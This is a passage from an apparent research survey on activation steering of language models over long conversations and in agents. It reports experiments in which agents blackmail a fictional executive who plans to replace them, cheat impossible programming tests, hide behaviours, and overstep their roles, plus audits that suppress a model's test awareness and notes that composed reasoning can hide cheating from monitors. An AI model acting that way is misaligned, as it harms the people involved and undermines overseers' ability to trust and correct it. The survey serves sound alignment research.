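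### Is the cache to blame?

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a steered model can grow less coherent over a long conversation, even when its single answers look good. They think this happens because the model stores the results of steered activations and keeps reusing them, so the effects of a local change build up. They call this KV-cache contamination on *Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for their paper *Prompt–Activation Duality*. Controlling the model with a prompt caused no such decline, so they conclude that long context alone isn't the problem.

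Kang and colleagues' remedy imitates a system prompt, which influences later tokens through attention. They extract the prompt's contribution to the attention output and use it as the steering signal, with a gate that adjusts the signal for each token. The resulting changes are smaller than those from ordinary steering of the residual stream, and later layers can process them much as they would a real prompt's influence. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards various personas, the average drift in coherence was −18.6 with standard steering and −1.9 with their method. Trait expression at turn 10 was 78.0% with standard steering and 93.1% with their method.

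These improvements are large, but they don't show that the cache caused the deterioration, because the remedy also changes where the steering is applied, its strength and its source. The comparison with prompting rules out conversation length as the cause. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the steered model imitates its own broken text, because a prompted model writes fluent answers and has no such text to imitate. A better test would let a conversation deteriorate, re-encode the same transcript with steering off, and check whether the next reply recovers. None of the studies in this section reports that experiment.

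Kang and colleagues also suggest that steering becomes reliable enough for production only when it follows the same pathways as a prompt. The cleaned vector is evidence against this, since it's added to the residual stream in the ordinary way and the model still gave good replies 80% of the time after 20 turns.

Belitsky and colleagues avoid repeated pushes altogether. They wait until the model has read the prompt, then edit the stored keys and values of its last token once:

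$$K' = K + c_k S_k, \qquad V' = V + c_v S_v$$

Here $S_k$ and $S_v$ are the mean differences between the keys and values from prompts with worked reasoning and those from prompts without it. The model doesn't process stored keys and values any further, so the edit can't compound. Belitsky and colleagues tested the edit on reasoning questions with single answers, with mixed results. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on grade-school mathematics. In a long conversation, a single edit might well fade, because every new message competes with it for attention.

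Occasional steering can also work over a long text. *VERS* (2026) describes steering a reasoning model away from expressions of doubt by adding a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. Steering removed 99–100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. Although every later token could attend to the steered positions, the text was not damaged, and repetition fell over the course of the answer. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same places, had little effect. These results fit the simple picture above, because only a small share of the attention can go to steered tokens.

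### Pushing only the tokens that need it

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared steering by a fixed amount with two methods that leave some tokens unsteered. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B malicious system prompts telling them either to hide their own mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress. They then used steering to restore honesty or compassion.

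Their direction $\hat{v}$ is the weight vector of a linear probe, scaled to length 1. It both predicts and controls the behaviour, perhaps because it points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.94 to 0.99, except for honesty in Qwen, where it was 0.80.

Let $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$ be a token's projection and $m$ the probe's boundary between bad and good behaviour. Let $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ be the mean and standard deviation of the projections for good answers, and $\Delta$ the gap between the averages for good and bad answers. Fixed steering pushes every token by the same amount:

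$$h' = h + \alpha \Delta\, \hat{v}$$

Steering to a target moves every token below the boundary to the same projection:

$$h' = h + (\mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+ - \rho)\, \hat{v} \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

Mirroring reflects such tokens across the boundary, and overshoots if $\alpha$ is above 1:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\, \hat{v} \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

Suppose that the boundary is 0, bad answers average −2, good answers average 2, and $\sigma^+$ and $\alpha$ are both 1. Three tokens would then move as follows:

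| Projection before | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Fixed steering pushes every token, including those already on the honest side of the boundary, while a method that uses the boundary leaves those tokens alone. In a long conversation, this can limit how much the steering effect builds up as the model reads its own earlier answers. As honest answers accumulate in the transcript, more tokens should fall on the honest side without steering, so the method stops pushing them.

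The experiments used much higher strengths than this example. For honesty in Llama, fixed steering and mirroring used $\alpha = 4$, and the target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average for good answers. This distance is less extreme than it sounds because $\sigma^+$ comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do.

A judge model scored single replies from 0 to 100:

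| Trait and model | Good prompt | Malicious prompt | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, Llama | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Honesty, Qwen | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Compassion, Llama | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Compassion, Qwen | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |

For these results, the researchers steered the system prompt and the user's message as well as the answer. When they steered only the answer, honesty in Llama reached just 38 to 42. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing how the model processed the malicious prompt. That change reaches the answer through the cache, so steering effects carried by the cache can sometimes help.

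The multi-turn tests used the same or similar steering strengths. In each of 20 honesty scenarios, the model played an agent responsible for a failure, such as publishing a live password key, and a simulated user asked about a different part of the failure in each of five turns. For compassion, a second copy of the model played a distressed person in 40 ten-turn conversations.

All three methods restored the trait throughout the conversation. In Llama, replies stayed coherent over the five turns on honesty, but under fixed steering they became less coherent over the ten turns on compassion. The methods differed most in repetition. Herbster and colleagues counted sentences that closely resembled an earlier one and four-word sequences that had already occurred. Both counts rise in any conversation as the history grows, so they also measured unsteered models. Mirroring added the least repetition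 and fixed steering the most. In the compassion test, the share of repeated sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9 under fixed steering but stayed level under mirroring. In Qwen, too, the traits were more stable over the conversation with steering than without it.

Mirroring also did the least damage to Llama's general abilities. Unsteered Llama scores 82.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With honesty steering, it scored 78.9% under mirroring, about 69% under fixed steering and 65.8% under the target method. The target method scored lowest because Llama's activations on ordinary text tend to fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the method kept steering tokens that needed no correction. With compassion steering, the target method lowered Llama's score by only four points. In Qwen, neither mirroring nor the target method lowered the score by more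 than about 2.5 points.

Some of mirroring's advantage may come from steering the model more weakly, since it also restored honesty less than the other methods did in both models. Herbster and colleagues didn't compare the methods at strengths that restore a trait equally well. The best evidence that mirroring's advantage isn't only due to weaker steering comes from compassion in Qwen, where it restored the trait slightly better than the other methods and still preserved the model's abilities.

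### Among Us and other unfamiliar tests

Herbster and colleagues also tested their honesty vector on tasks they hadn't used to build it. In the deception game *Among Us*, two impostors hide among crewmates and lie to them during discussions. Steering only the impostors, all played by Llama, raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with mirroring. Steering also raised the crewmates' win rate when Qwen played.

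This test left out fixed steering so that a loss of ability couldn't explain the result. But the target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points with the same vector, so some of the 95% could come from impostors playing badly. Mirroring lowered the score by about three points, so its 80% is the safer figure. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful control.

The vector also worked on three other tests with Llama:

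- On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with fixed steering and 75.5% with mirroring.
- AuditBench contains models with a hidden behaviour that they won't admit to. An investigating agent discovered the behaviour 83–91% of the time when it could use either selective method, compared with 42–44% without steering.
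- Fine-tuning on risky financial data made the model broadly misaligned and lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with mirroring.

In the fine-tuned model, steering restored honesty more fully than other behaviour. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering lowered it only to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Still, a vector that works after later fine-tuning is useful to an auditor, who may have access to a trusted earlier version of a model.

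### When the user pulls the other way

The simulated users in these tests had no stake in which trait won, but in *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026), a second model played a user who argued for one of two competing values, such as self-direction or security, over ten turns. The researchers pushed the assistant towards the same value or the opposite one, using either a system prompt or a mean-difference vector.

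When the user and the steering pushed for opposing values, the model ended up expressing the value it favoured by default in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether the user or the steering was pushing for that value. System prompts that opposed the model's preference often stopped working after a few turns, although the text stayed fluent.

The vector's effect reversed less often, but steering in some directions made the text collapse into loops. With a user who agreed with the steering, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 91.0 out of 100 for coherence when steered towards self-direction and 28.5 when steered towards security. Both Llama models leaned towards universalism over power, yet steering them towards universalism did more damage. The more easily damaged direction therefore isn't always the one the model leans away from, and a test in one direction reveals little about the other.

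Liscio and colleagues also let the strength depend on the activation:

$$\alpha' = \alpha\; \mathrm{sigmoid}(-h \cdot v)$$

Scaling the push adaptively with a sigmoid raised Llama-3.1-8B's coherence from 28.5 to 74.1 in the security case, though in general it delayed the collapse and didn't prevent it. Since the sigmoid is always below 1, the adaptive push is weaker than the fixed one at the same $\alpha$, which could account for much of the improvement.

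The researchers tracked the values by re-encoding each conversation and applying a probe, so the reading depends only on the text, not on the added vector. But a reply stuck in a loop may keep repeating words associated with the value, so the reading can stay steady even when the answers are useless. The researchers didn't check the probe against human judgements.

Some steering methods weaken over long conversations. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method trained only on single replies. When ten separate requests were joined into one conversation, the overall score on turns 2 to 10 was 0.65 lower than when the same requests were asked alone, and by turn 10 it had fallen to 0.75. Adding earlier turns to half of the training examples kept the score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. So, at least for trained methods, some of the weakness in long conversations comes from training on short ones.

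### Changing the behaviour midway

A user may want the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, when the transcript is already full of the old one. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this situation. The method converts a written reminder, such as a description of an anxious assistant, into extra keys and values that a few layers can attend to. The reminder never appears in the transcript, so an experimenter can swap it at any point.

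They tested it in 204 conversations of 8, 16 or 24 turns. Just over halfway through, the user asked for a change of style, for example from dismissive to anxious. A judge model scored the later replies for the new style and the old one, and the researchers subtracted the second score from the first. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper's summary figures and its detailed results disagree about which method did best:

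| Method | Summary figure | Average of the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | not given | 0.35 |
| Original system prompt | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Memory inception | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| System prompt added at the change | not given | 0.84 |

The detailed results cover six changes of style at three lengths, and the right-hand column weights all 18 combinations equally. Uneven numbers of conversations seem unlikely to explain such a large gap for the steering vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector and memory inception were nearly equal, at 1.55 and 1.52, compared with 1.11 without steering. The user's request alone evidently produced most of the change on that model.

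Both methods seem to help a model change style, and neither is clearly better. Memory inception lowered the quality of Qwen's replies more than the steering vector did. In the worst case, a change from dismissive to anxious over 24 turns, memory inception lowered the score from 8.44 to 3.98, while the vector scored 7.42. Liu and colleagues left the new system prompt out of their main comparison because it takes up more of the cache, but someone who can add one has little reason to use either method.

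Liu and colleagues also placed 8,000 to 24,000 tokens of text before a conversation, written in the style opposite to the steered one. Where the steering vector had an effect, the effect largely persisted as the text got longer. Qwen's score for staying anxious was 5.7 out of 10 after the shortest text and 6.1 after the longest, compared with 5.0 and 4.7 without steering. But the vector never made Qwen dismissive. Its score for that style was about 1.0 at every length, with or without steering.

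### Longer conversations and real users

No conversation in these studies lasted more than 24 turns. In the 20-turn test, the model could write at most 300 tokens per turn, or 6,000 in total, which is less than some reasoning models write in a single answer. A test that short could easily miss a gradual build-up of repetition, and the model steered with the cleaned vector was already losing fluency by the end.

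The users in these studies were other models or fixed scripts. A script moves on to its next question even when the model's last reply repeated the same text over and over. A person would probably complain, rephrase the question or start again, and any of these could rescue the conversation or make it worse. People also change the subject. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less consistent and more persuasive than their simulated one. Agents present a different problem, because much of the new text in their context comes from tools.

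## Has steering changed what agents do?

Steering has made agents ask fewer questions, call more or fewer tools, stop when an instruction makes no sense, and blackmail a fictional executive more or less often. Most of the evidence comes from runs of a few steps, or from single decisions taken out of longer runs. The most common measure is the number of tool calls, which can show that an agent behaves differently but not whether it does its job better.

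Some researchers build steering vectors from short texts or single prompts and then apply them to an agent, while others extract them from records of agents at work.

### Asking for help or acting alone

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap reused vectors from single prompts to try to control five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and risk calibration (roughly, willingness to take chances).

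Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt should bring out a trait and the other should suppress it. A sparse autoencoder broke down the activation at the last token of each prompt into features, and a linear probe learned to predict the trait from them. Yap then converted the probe's weights $w$ back into a vector that can be added to activations:

$$v = W_{\text{dec}}^\top w$$

Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the autoencoder's direction for one feature, so $v$ is a sum of feature directions weighted by the probe.

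The agent worked through 50 scenarios in a ReAct-style format. It could run code, search the web, read files, write files or ask the user a question. Yap prepared the tool results in advance and stopped each run after five turns. Yap ran each scenario under one unsteered and 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. The table shows the results of adding the autonomy vector at every token.

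| Strength | Questions to the user per run | Other tool calls per run | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At strength 2, questions to the user fell from 78% of all tool calls to 5%. Nearly half of the calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did. Yap reports a Cohen's $d$ of 1.01 for the rise in other tool calls (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43), meaning that the average rose by about one standard deviation of single runs. This is a large effect, but its exact size is uncertain with 50 runs per condition.

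Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly change one shared trait, the willingness to act without asking. This is hard to judge from the scores because any run without a question to the user counts as autonomous, so a model that has broken down and does nothing gets a perfect score. At strength 2, the persistence and risk-calibration vectors raised the autonomy score more than the autonomy vector did ($d$ = 1.29 for each, against 0.94). But Yap reports that these two vectors suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions, so their higher scores don't show greater independence.

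The evidence for a shared trait is stronger for the other three vectors, which also raised the number of other tool calls ($d$ between 0.62 and 1.00). Yap built one of them, the deference vector, from prompts about following instructions literally and not challenging the user, and adding it made the model ask fewer questions. The deference score counts questions as deference, so by that measure the vector reduced deference.

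The tool-use and risk-calibration vectors come from the same autoencoder and layer, have similar lengths, and are nearly at right angles. Their probes were almost equally accurate, with $R^2$ (the share of variation in the labels that a probe explains) at 0.792 and 0.795. At strength 3, the tool-use vector raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 4.00 per run, almost all of them web searches. The $d$ for this increase was only 0.39, which implies a very large spread across runs, so a few runs probably made most of the searches. Yap reports that the risk-calibration vector produced no increase, and describes its direction as one that predicts the trait without causing it.

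Yap's other figures weaken the contrast. In the comparison across traits at strength 2, the risk-calibration vector has an effect of 0.26 on other tool calls and the tool-use vector has an effect of 0.62, but with 50 runs each, that gap could be chance. The risk-calibration vector also increased Yap's measure of risk-taking, the share of calls that run code or write files ($d$ = 0.40). The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the risk direction has no effect. Yap reports no random-direction control, although the risk-calibration vector partly serves as one for the tool-use vector.

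### When does the model decide to call a tool?

Yap also added the autonomy vector only during decoding, which had no significant effect ($d$ = 0.13 at strength 1 and 0.02 at strength 2). At strength 2, steering only during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, gave $d$ = 0.61, and steering throughout gave 1.01. Yap infers that the model chooses between asking and acting during prefill. Three quarters of this model's layers are recurrent, so they carry forward a running state instead of looking up a stored entry for each earlier token. Yap suggests that this state preserves the choice.

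There may be a simpler explanation, which would apply to ordinary transformers too. A model predicts the first token of its answer from the activation at the last prompt token, which is part of prefill. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B in a mode where that first token is either a special marker that opens a tool call or the start of an ordinary reply. Steering that starts after the last prompt token is too late to change that choice. Yap's agent may write some reasoning before it acts, in which case this would explain only part of the result.

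Gong and colleagues built their vector from 300 pairs of single-turn prompts that contained instructions for calling a tool. The prompts in each pair differed in one verb. A request to "write" a function led to a tool call, and a request to "discuss" it led to a text reply. They took the mean difference across the pairs at layer 24, at the last token of the prompt, and added or subtracted it once at that position.

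On new coding prompts, adding the vector raised the marker's score from 25.1 to 32.5, about the same as on prompts that lead to a tool call without steering. The researchers then tested the vector at points taken from customer-service runs in τ²-Bench, an agent benchmark. These contexts were 5,000 to 16,000 tokens long and gave the agent 16 to 43 tools to choose from.

| Test | Adding produced a tool call | Subtracting prevented one |
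|---|---|---|
| New coding prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, databases and email | 100% | 100% |
| τ²-Bench runs | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| τ²-Bench runs, random vector | 0% | 1.5% |

The researchers adjusted the vector's length to suit each kind of task for web search, databases and email, but left it unchanged in the agent runs. The vector's effect clearly carried over to these runs, since the random vector did almost nothing, but it became much less reliable. Adding the vector raised the marker's score by an average of 19.4 in the agent runs, compared with 7.4 on the coding prompts, yet the vector still failed on 30% of turns. The marker's score must have started much lower in the agent runs.

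The researchers also studied what the vector represents. The prompt's template for writing a tool call strongly encourages the model to call a tool. The probability that a neutral request led to a tool call was 85% with the full prompt and close to zero without the template. Verbs such as "discuss" activate features that suppress this tendency, and the vector mostly represents the absence of that suppression. When the researchers silenced five of the suppressing features, the share of "discuss"-type prompts that led to a tool call rose from zero to 25.5%. Adding the vector might therefore do little in a prompt that doesn't already encourage tool calls.

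The same method worked in six other models. Averaged over adding and subtracting the direction, it changed between 48% and 85% of the decisions in τ²-Bench runs, depending on the model. Each test targeted a single decision. Gong and colleagues didn't measure whether the model then chose the right tool, filled in valid values or finished the task.

### Vectors from agent runs

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, did measure whether the task succeeded. They told five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to start every step with a heading, such as one for reasoning, running code, searching or asking the user. GPT-4o wrote 60 example runs in this format. The researchers passed those runs through each model and subtracted the average activation at tool headings from the average at reasoning headings. The vector therefore comes from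 agent runs that the steered model did not produce itself.

They added the steering vector during decoding, only at the token that opens a heading, so Yap's null result for decoding doesn't hold in general. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.93 tool calls per problem to 0.35, while its accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. Mistral-Small went from 1.55 calls to 0.13 and lost more accuracy, falling from 76.0% to 65.4%.

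The losses were larger on questions that need current information. The next table gives accuracy on those questions, with the average number of tool calls in brackets. Adding the vector was meant to reduce searching, and ablating it increased searching.

| Model | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49% (1.67) | 39% (1.12) | 40% (2.92) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% (2.05) | 45% (1.50) | 44% (3.87) |
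| Mistral-Nemo | 59% (1.19) | 47% (1.20) | 45% (1.87) |
| Mistral-Small | 62% (1.73) | 49% (1.48) | 51% (3.20) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% (2.08) | 49% (1.90) | 48% (2.99) |

Much of the accuracy loss from steering probably comes from disturbing the activation at a point where the model plans its next step. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the loss under addition to missing searches, since these questions can't be answered from memory. Missing searches can't be the main reason, because accuracy fell by about the same amount when the models searched more. In Mistral-Nemo, adding the vector lowered accuracy by 12 points without changing the number of searches. Someone who counted only tool calls would have concluded that steering worked cleanly in both directions.

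In the study's 70-billion-parameter model, a linear probe separated code headings from reasoning headings perfectly, but steering with its direction reduced tool calls less than steering with the mean difference. The probe's direction left 1.24 tool calls per mathematics problem, compared with 0.24 for the mean difference. Random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had much weaker effects than the mean difference.

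Chen and colleagues tested whether a vector taken from headings only suppresses a particular string of characters. They had Llama-3.1-8B write its actions in JSON, a structured data format, with no headings. The vector still removed 64% of tool calls, with almost no change in accuracy. A vector built from JSON runs removed only 15.5% of calls when the model used headings, so the format affects how well even vectors from agent runs work.

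Steering vectors can also come from an agent's own successes and failures. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) stored activations from earlier attempts at tasks. If an agent had both succeeded and failed at a task, they contrasted the two runs; if it had only failed, they contrasted its useful steps with repeated or invalid ones. For a new task, their method finds the most similar earlier tasks, computes a vector from the activations stored for them and adds it at every token the agent writes.

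The table gives success rates in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere.

| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23.9% | 30.6% | 39.6% |
| One contrastive vector for all tasks | 23.9% | 26.9% | 47.0% |
| Vector chosen for each task | 31.3% | 40.3% | 56.7% |
| Written workflows in the prompt | 32.8% | 53.0% | 62.7% |
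| Workflows and chosen vector | 38.8% | 61.2% | 66.4% |

Steering helped in all three models when the vector suited the task, but written instructions helped more, and combining the two helped most. For Qwen3-8B, though, the combination scored only slightly higher than written instructions alone (66.4% against 62.7%). These percentages are consistent with a test of 134 tasks, in which the difference would be five tasks.

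The fixed vector did far worse on WebShop, an online shopping test, where it lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 46.3 to 20.7. The chosen vectors raised the score slightly, to 48.2. Taking vectors from agent runs evidently does not guarantee success. A household agent needs to search in one task and heat something in the next, and a vector that averages all the differences between successful and failed runs may suit neither task. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this as they pooled more old tasks. Features for general habits such as exploring kept growing, while features for placing objects or searching systematically peaked and then declined.

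### Stopping, and staying in role

Some agents operate a phone or computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. They tend to carry on when an instruction can't sensibly be followed. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two kinds of faulty instruction. Some contradict themselves, such as "press delete to save the file", and others don't match the screen, such as "press the red button" when every button is blue. In both cases, the agent should stop and report the problem.

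Their method prompts the agent to check whether the instruction is feasible. It also uses two directions as detectors, one for each kind of fault. If either detector fires, the method adds a third vector that pushes the agent towards stopping. The researchers built the detectors from matched feasible and faulty instructions. They built the third vector by attaching two ready-made endings to ordinary tasks, one where the agent stops and one where it clicks, and comparing the activations. The vectors therefore come from an agent's real prompts and screenshots, but not from complete runs.

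| Agent and method | Feasible tasks | Contradictory instructions | Instructions that don't fit the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| with the prompt | 73.8% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| with prompt and steering | 71.4% | 44.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| with the prompt | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| with prompt and steering | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

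Steering added a great deal to the prompt's effect, especially in UI-Venus, which the prompt alone had hardly changed. In the five agents tested, adding steering lowered performance on feasible tasks by at most three points more than the prompt alone did. Some agents had mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway, so steering them towards stopping is a sensible remedy.

It is less clear that steering is necessary, because once a detector has fired, ordinary software could stop the agent without changing anything inside the model. For practical use, steering should be compared with this simple rule. If the rule worked as well, the benefit would come from the detectors rather than the steering. The test also scores one decision at a time, so an agent that stops correctly at one step might still have done something harmful at an earlier one.

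In a team of agents, each copy of the model has a job, such as programmer or reviewer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, tried to stop agents from doing each other's jobs, for instance when a reviewer rewrites the code instead of commenting on it. (This is a different matter from whether a model takes a passage to come from the user or from a tool.) Their vector for a role is the mean difference between activations with and without the role's instruction in the prompt, so adding it strengthens an instruction that the agent already has. A probe trained on agent runs estimates the probability $p$ that the agent is overstepping, and the push is proportional to it:

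$$h' = h + \alpha p\, v$$

The method takes the vector from single prompts and the detector from agent runs. The researchers tested it on 1,200 software projects in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which a team of agents writes a program. The table shows the share of projects in which at least one agent overstepped.

| Method | ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B | MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
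| Role instructions only | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.9% | 18.8% |
| Checking and regenerating answers | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 19.3% |
| Steering | 7.8% | 7.8% |

This is one of the few tests that steered agents through a whole piece of work and scored what they produced. Quality rose by 10% to 11%, and the teams used 27% to 39% fewer tokens. An agent that writes less has fewer chances to overstep, so the vector may work partly by making answers shorter. The rise in quality suggests that the agents weren't simply leaving out useful work. Repeating the test with the same detector and a vector of the same length from an unrelated instruction would show how much of the effect depends on the role.

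### Desperation, calm and blackmail

The best-known experiment on harmful behaviour by a steered agent used vectors from fiction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion $e$ is

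$$v_e = \bar h_e - \bar h$$

where $\bar h_e$ is the average over that emotion's stories and $\bar h$ is the average over all the emotions. Subtracting $\bar h$ removes what the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

They first tested the vectors on single prompts that asked the model to choose between two activities. They used its choices to compute Elo ratings, as in chess, for 64 activities. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings. Adding that vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to win about 77% of the time against a previously equal activity. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points. In these choices between two options, vectors that better predicted the model's preferences also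 changed them more when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85 across 35 emotions.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes the agent experiments. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rates as 72% with steering towards desperation and away from calm, and 0% with steering the opposite way.

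Other emotions had less obvious effects. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail. Moderate steering towards "anger" also increased it, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A lower blackmail rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is behaving better.

The second scenario concerned reward hacking, here meaning passing a programming test by cheating. No honest solution could meet the tasks' requirements, such as an impossibly short time limit, but a program could pass by exploiting a quirk of the tests. Without steering, activation along the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt and fell once a cheating solution had passed. Steering towards "calm" reduced cheating, while steering towards "desperate" increased it as much as steering away from "calm" did. Steering away from "calm" filled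 the model's text with outbursts in capital letters, but when the model was steered towards "desperate", its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so someone monitoring only the text could miss the cause.

These results include a baseline, steering in both directions and two quite different scenarios, so they are good evidence that the vectors change what the agent does. They are weaker evidence that desperation itself is responsible, because an unrelated learned direction might have disturbed the agent's safety training just as much.

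In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi made a stricter comparison. They steered Gemma-3-27B-IT with emotion vectors in a blackmail scenario where the agent acts through tools, and compared the effects with those of learned directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. The emotion vectors looked less distinctive next to these than they had on their own. This design can show how much of an effect is specific to emotion, which a baseline and a change of sign can't. The result is weak evidence about Claude, which is a different model with vectors built from its own stories. The Claude results also include a partial control, because the "calm" vector was built the same way as the "desperate" one but lowered blackmail. Before attributing the change in Claude to desperation, though, we would want to see the effect of an unrelated vector, such as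 one for cats.

Goldenberg and Gross also object that the vectors represent concepts of emotions, and that a real functional emotion would reorganise attention and decision-making over time. This objection bears on whether Claude has emotions, but it doesn't change the effect of steering on blackmail.

Fomin and colleagues also tested whether probes can predict harmful behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes identified the subject of a prompt almost perfectly, but the best probe for predicting the model's later behaviour was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. A probe that seems to detect an intention may therefore mostly be detecting the situation described in the prompt.

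*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a small experiment on Gemma 3 12B, compares a vector from agent runs with one from short texts in the same scenario. The unsteered model blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs. The first vector was the mean difference between runs that ended in blackmail and runs that didn't. A probe couldn't read the decision when the model first noticed its leverage, but by the end of the model's reasoning, it could rank a run that led to blackmail above one that didn't 74% of the time. Subtracting the vector lowered the blackmail rate to between 53% and 60%, a change within the noise. Ablating it at every layer lowered the rate to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish.

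The second vector came from 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation in a desperate or a calm tone.

| Push | Blackmail | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Random, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 15 runs per condition. The fall from ten cases of blackmail to two under weak steering towards calm is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from ten to twelve under steering towards desperation could easily be. Random vectors of the same length as the stronger calm vector destroyed the text completely, so the calm vector's effect was not just a result of its length. The experiment had no random control at strength 1, which gave the clearest result, and no comparison with unrelated learned directions.

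The vector from the agent's own runs failed here, while the one from a few short sentences worked, even though the two pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.75). The experimenter applied them at different layers and on different scales, which may explain the different results. Alternatively, the mean difference between the runs may reflect a decision the model has already made, while desperation influences how it reaches that decision.

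### Making a model less suspicious of a test

The blackmail scenario is contrived, and a capable model may recognise it as a test. If the model then behaves well, the auditor can't tell whether it would do the same in real use. With steering, the auditor may be able to check this by building a vector from the difference between prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, subtracting it while the model works through the scenario, and counting how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic described audits of this kind in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal representations linked to test awareness made misaligned behaviour more common in some scenarios.

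An increase in misbehaviour like this has two possible causes. The model may have been behaving well because it suspected a test, or steering may have weakened its safety training in general. Steering with unrelated learned vectors of the same length, such as those for cats and weather, would help separate the two. If they increase misbehaviour as much, the audit provides little evidence about test awareness.

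A lack of change in behaviour is harder to interpret. The steered model may mention tests less often but still take into account that it might be in one, just as the desperate version of Claude could cheat in a composed tone. A lower probe reading doesn't settle whether it does, because subtracting the direction can itself lower the reading.

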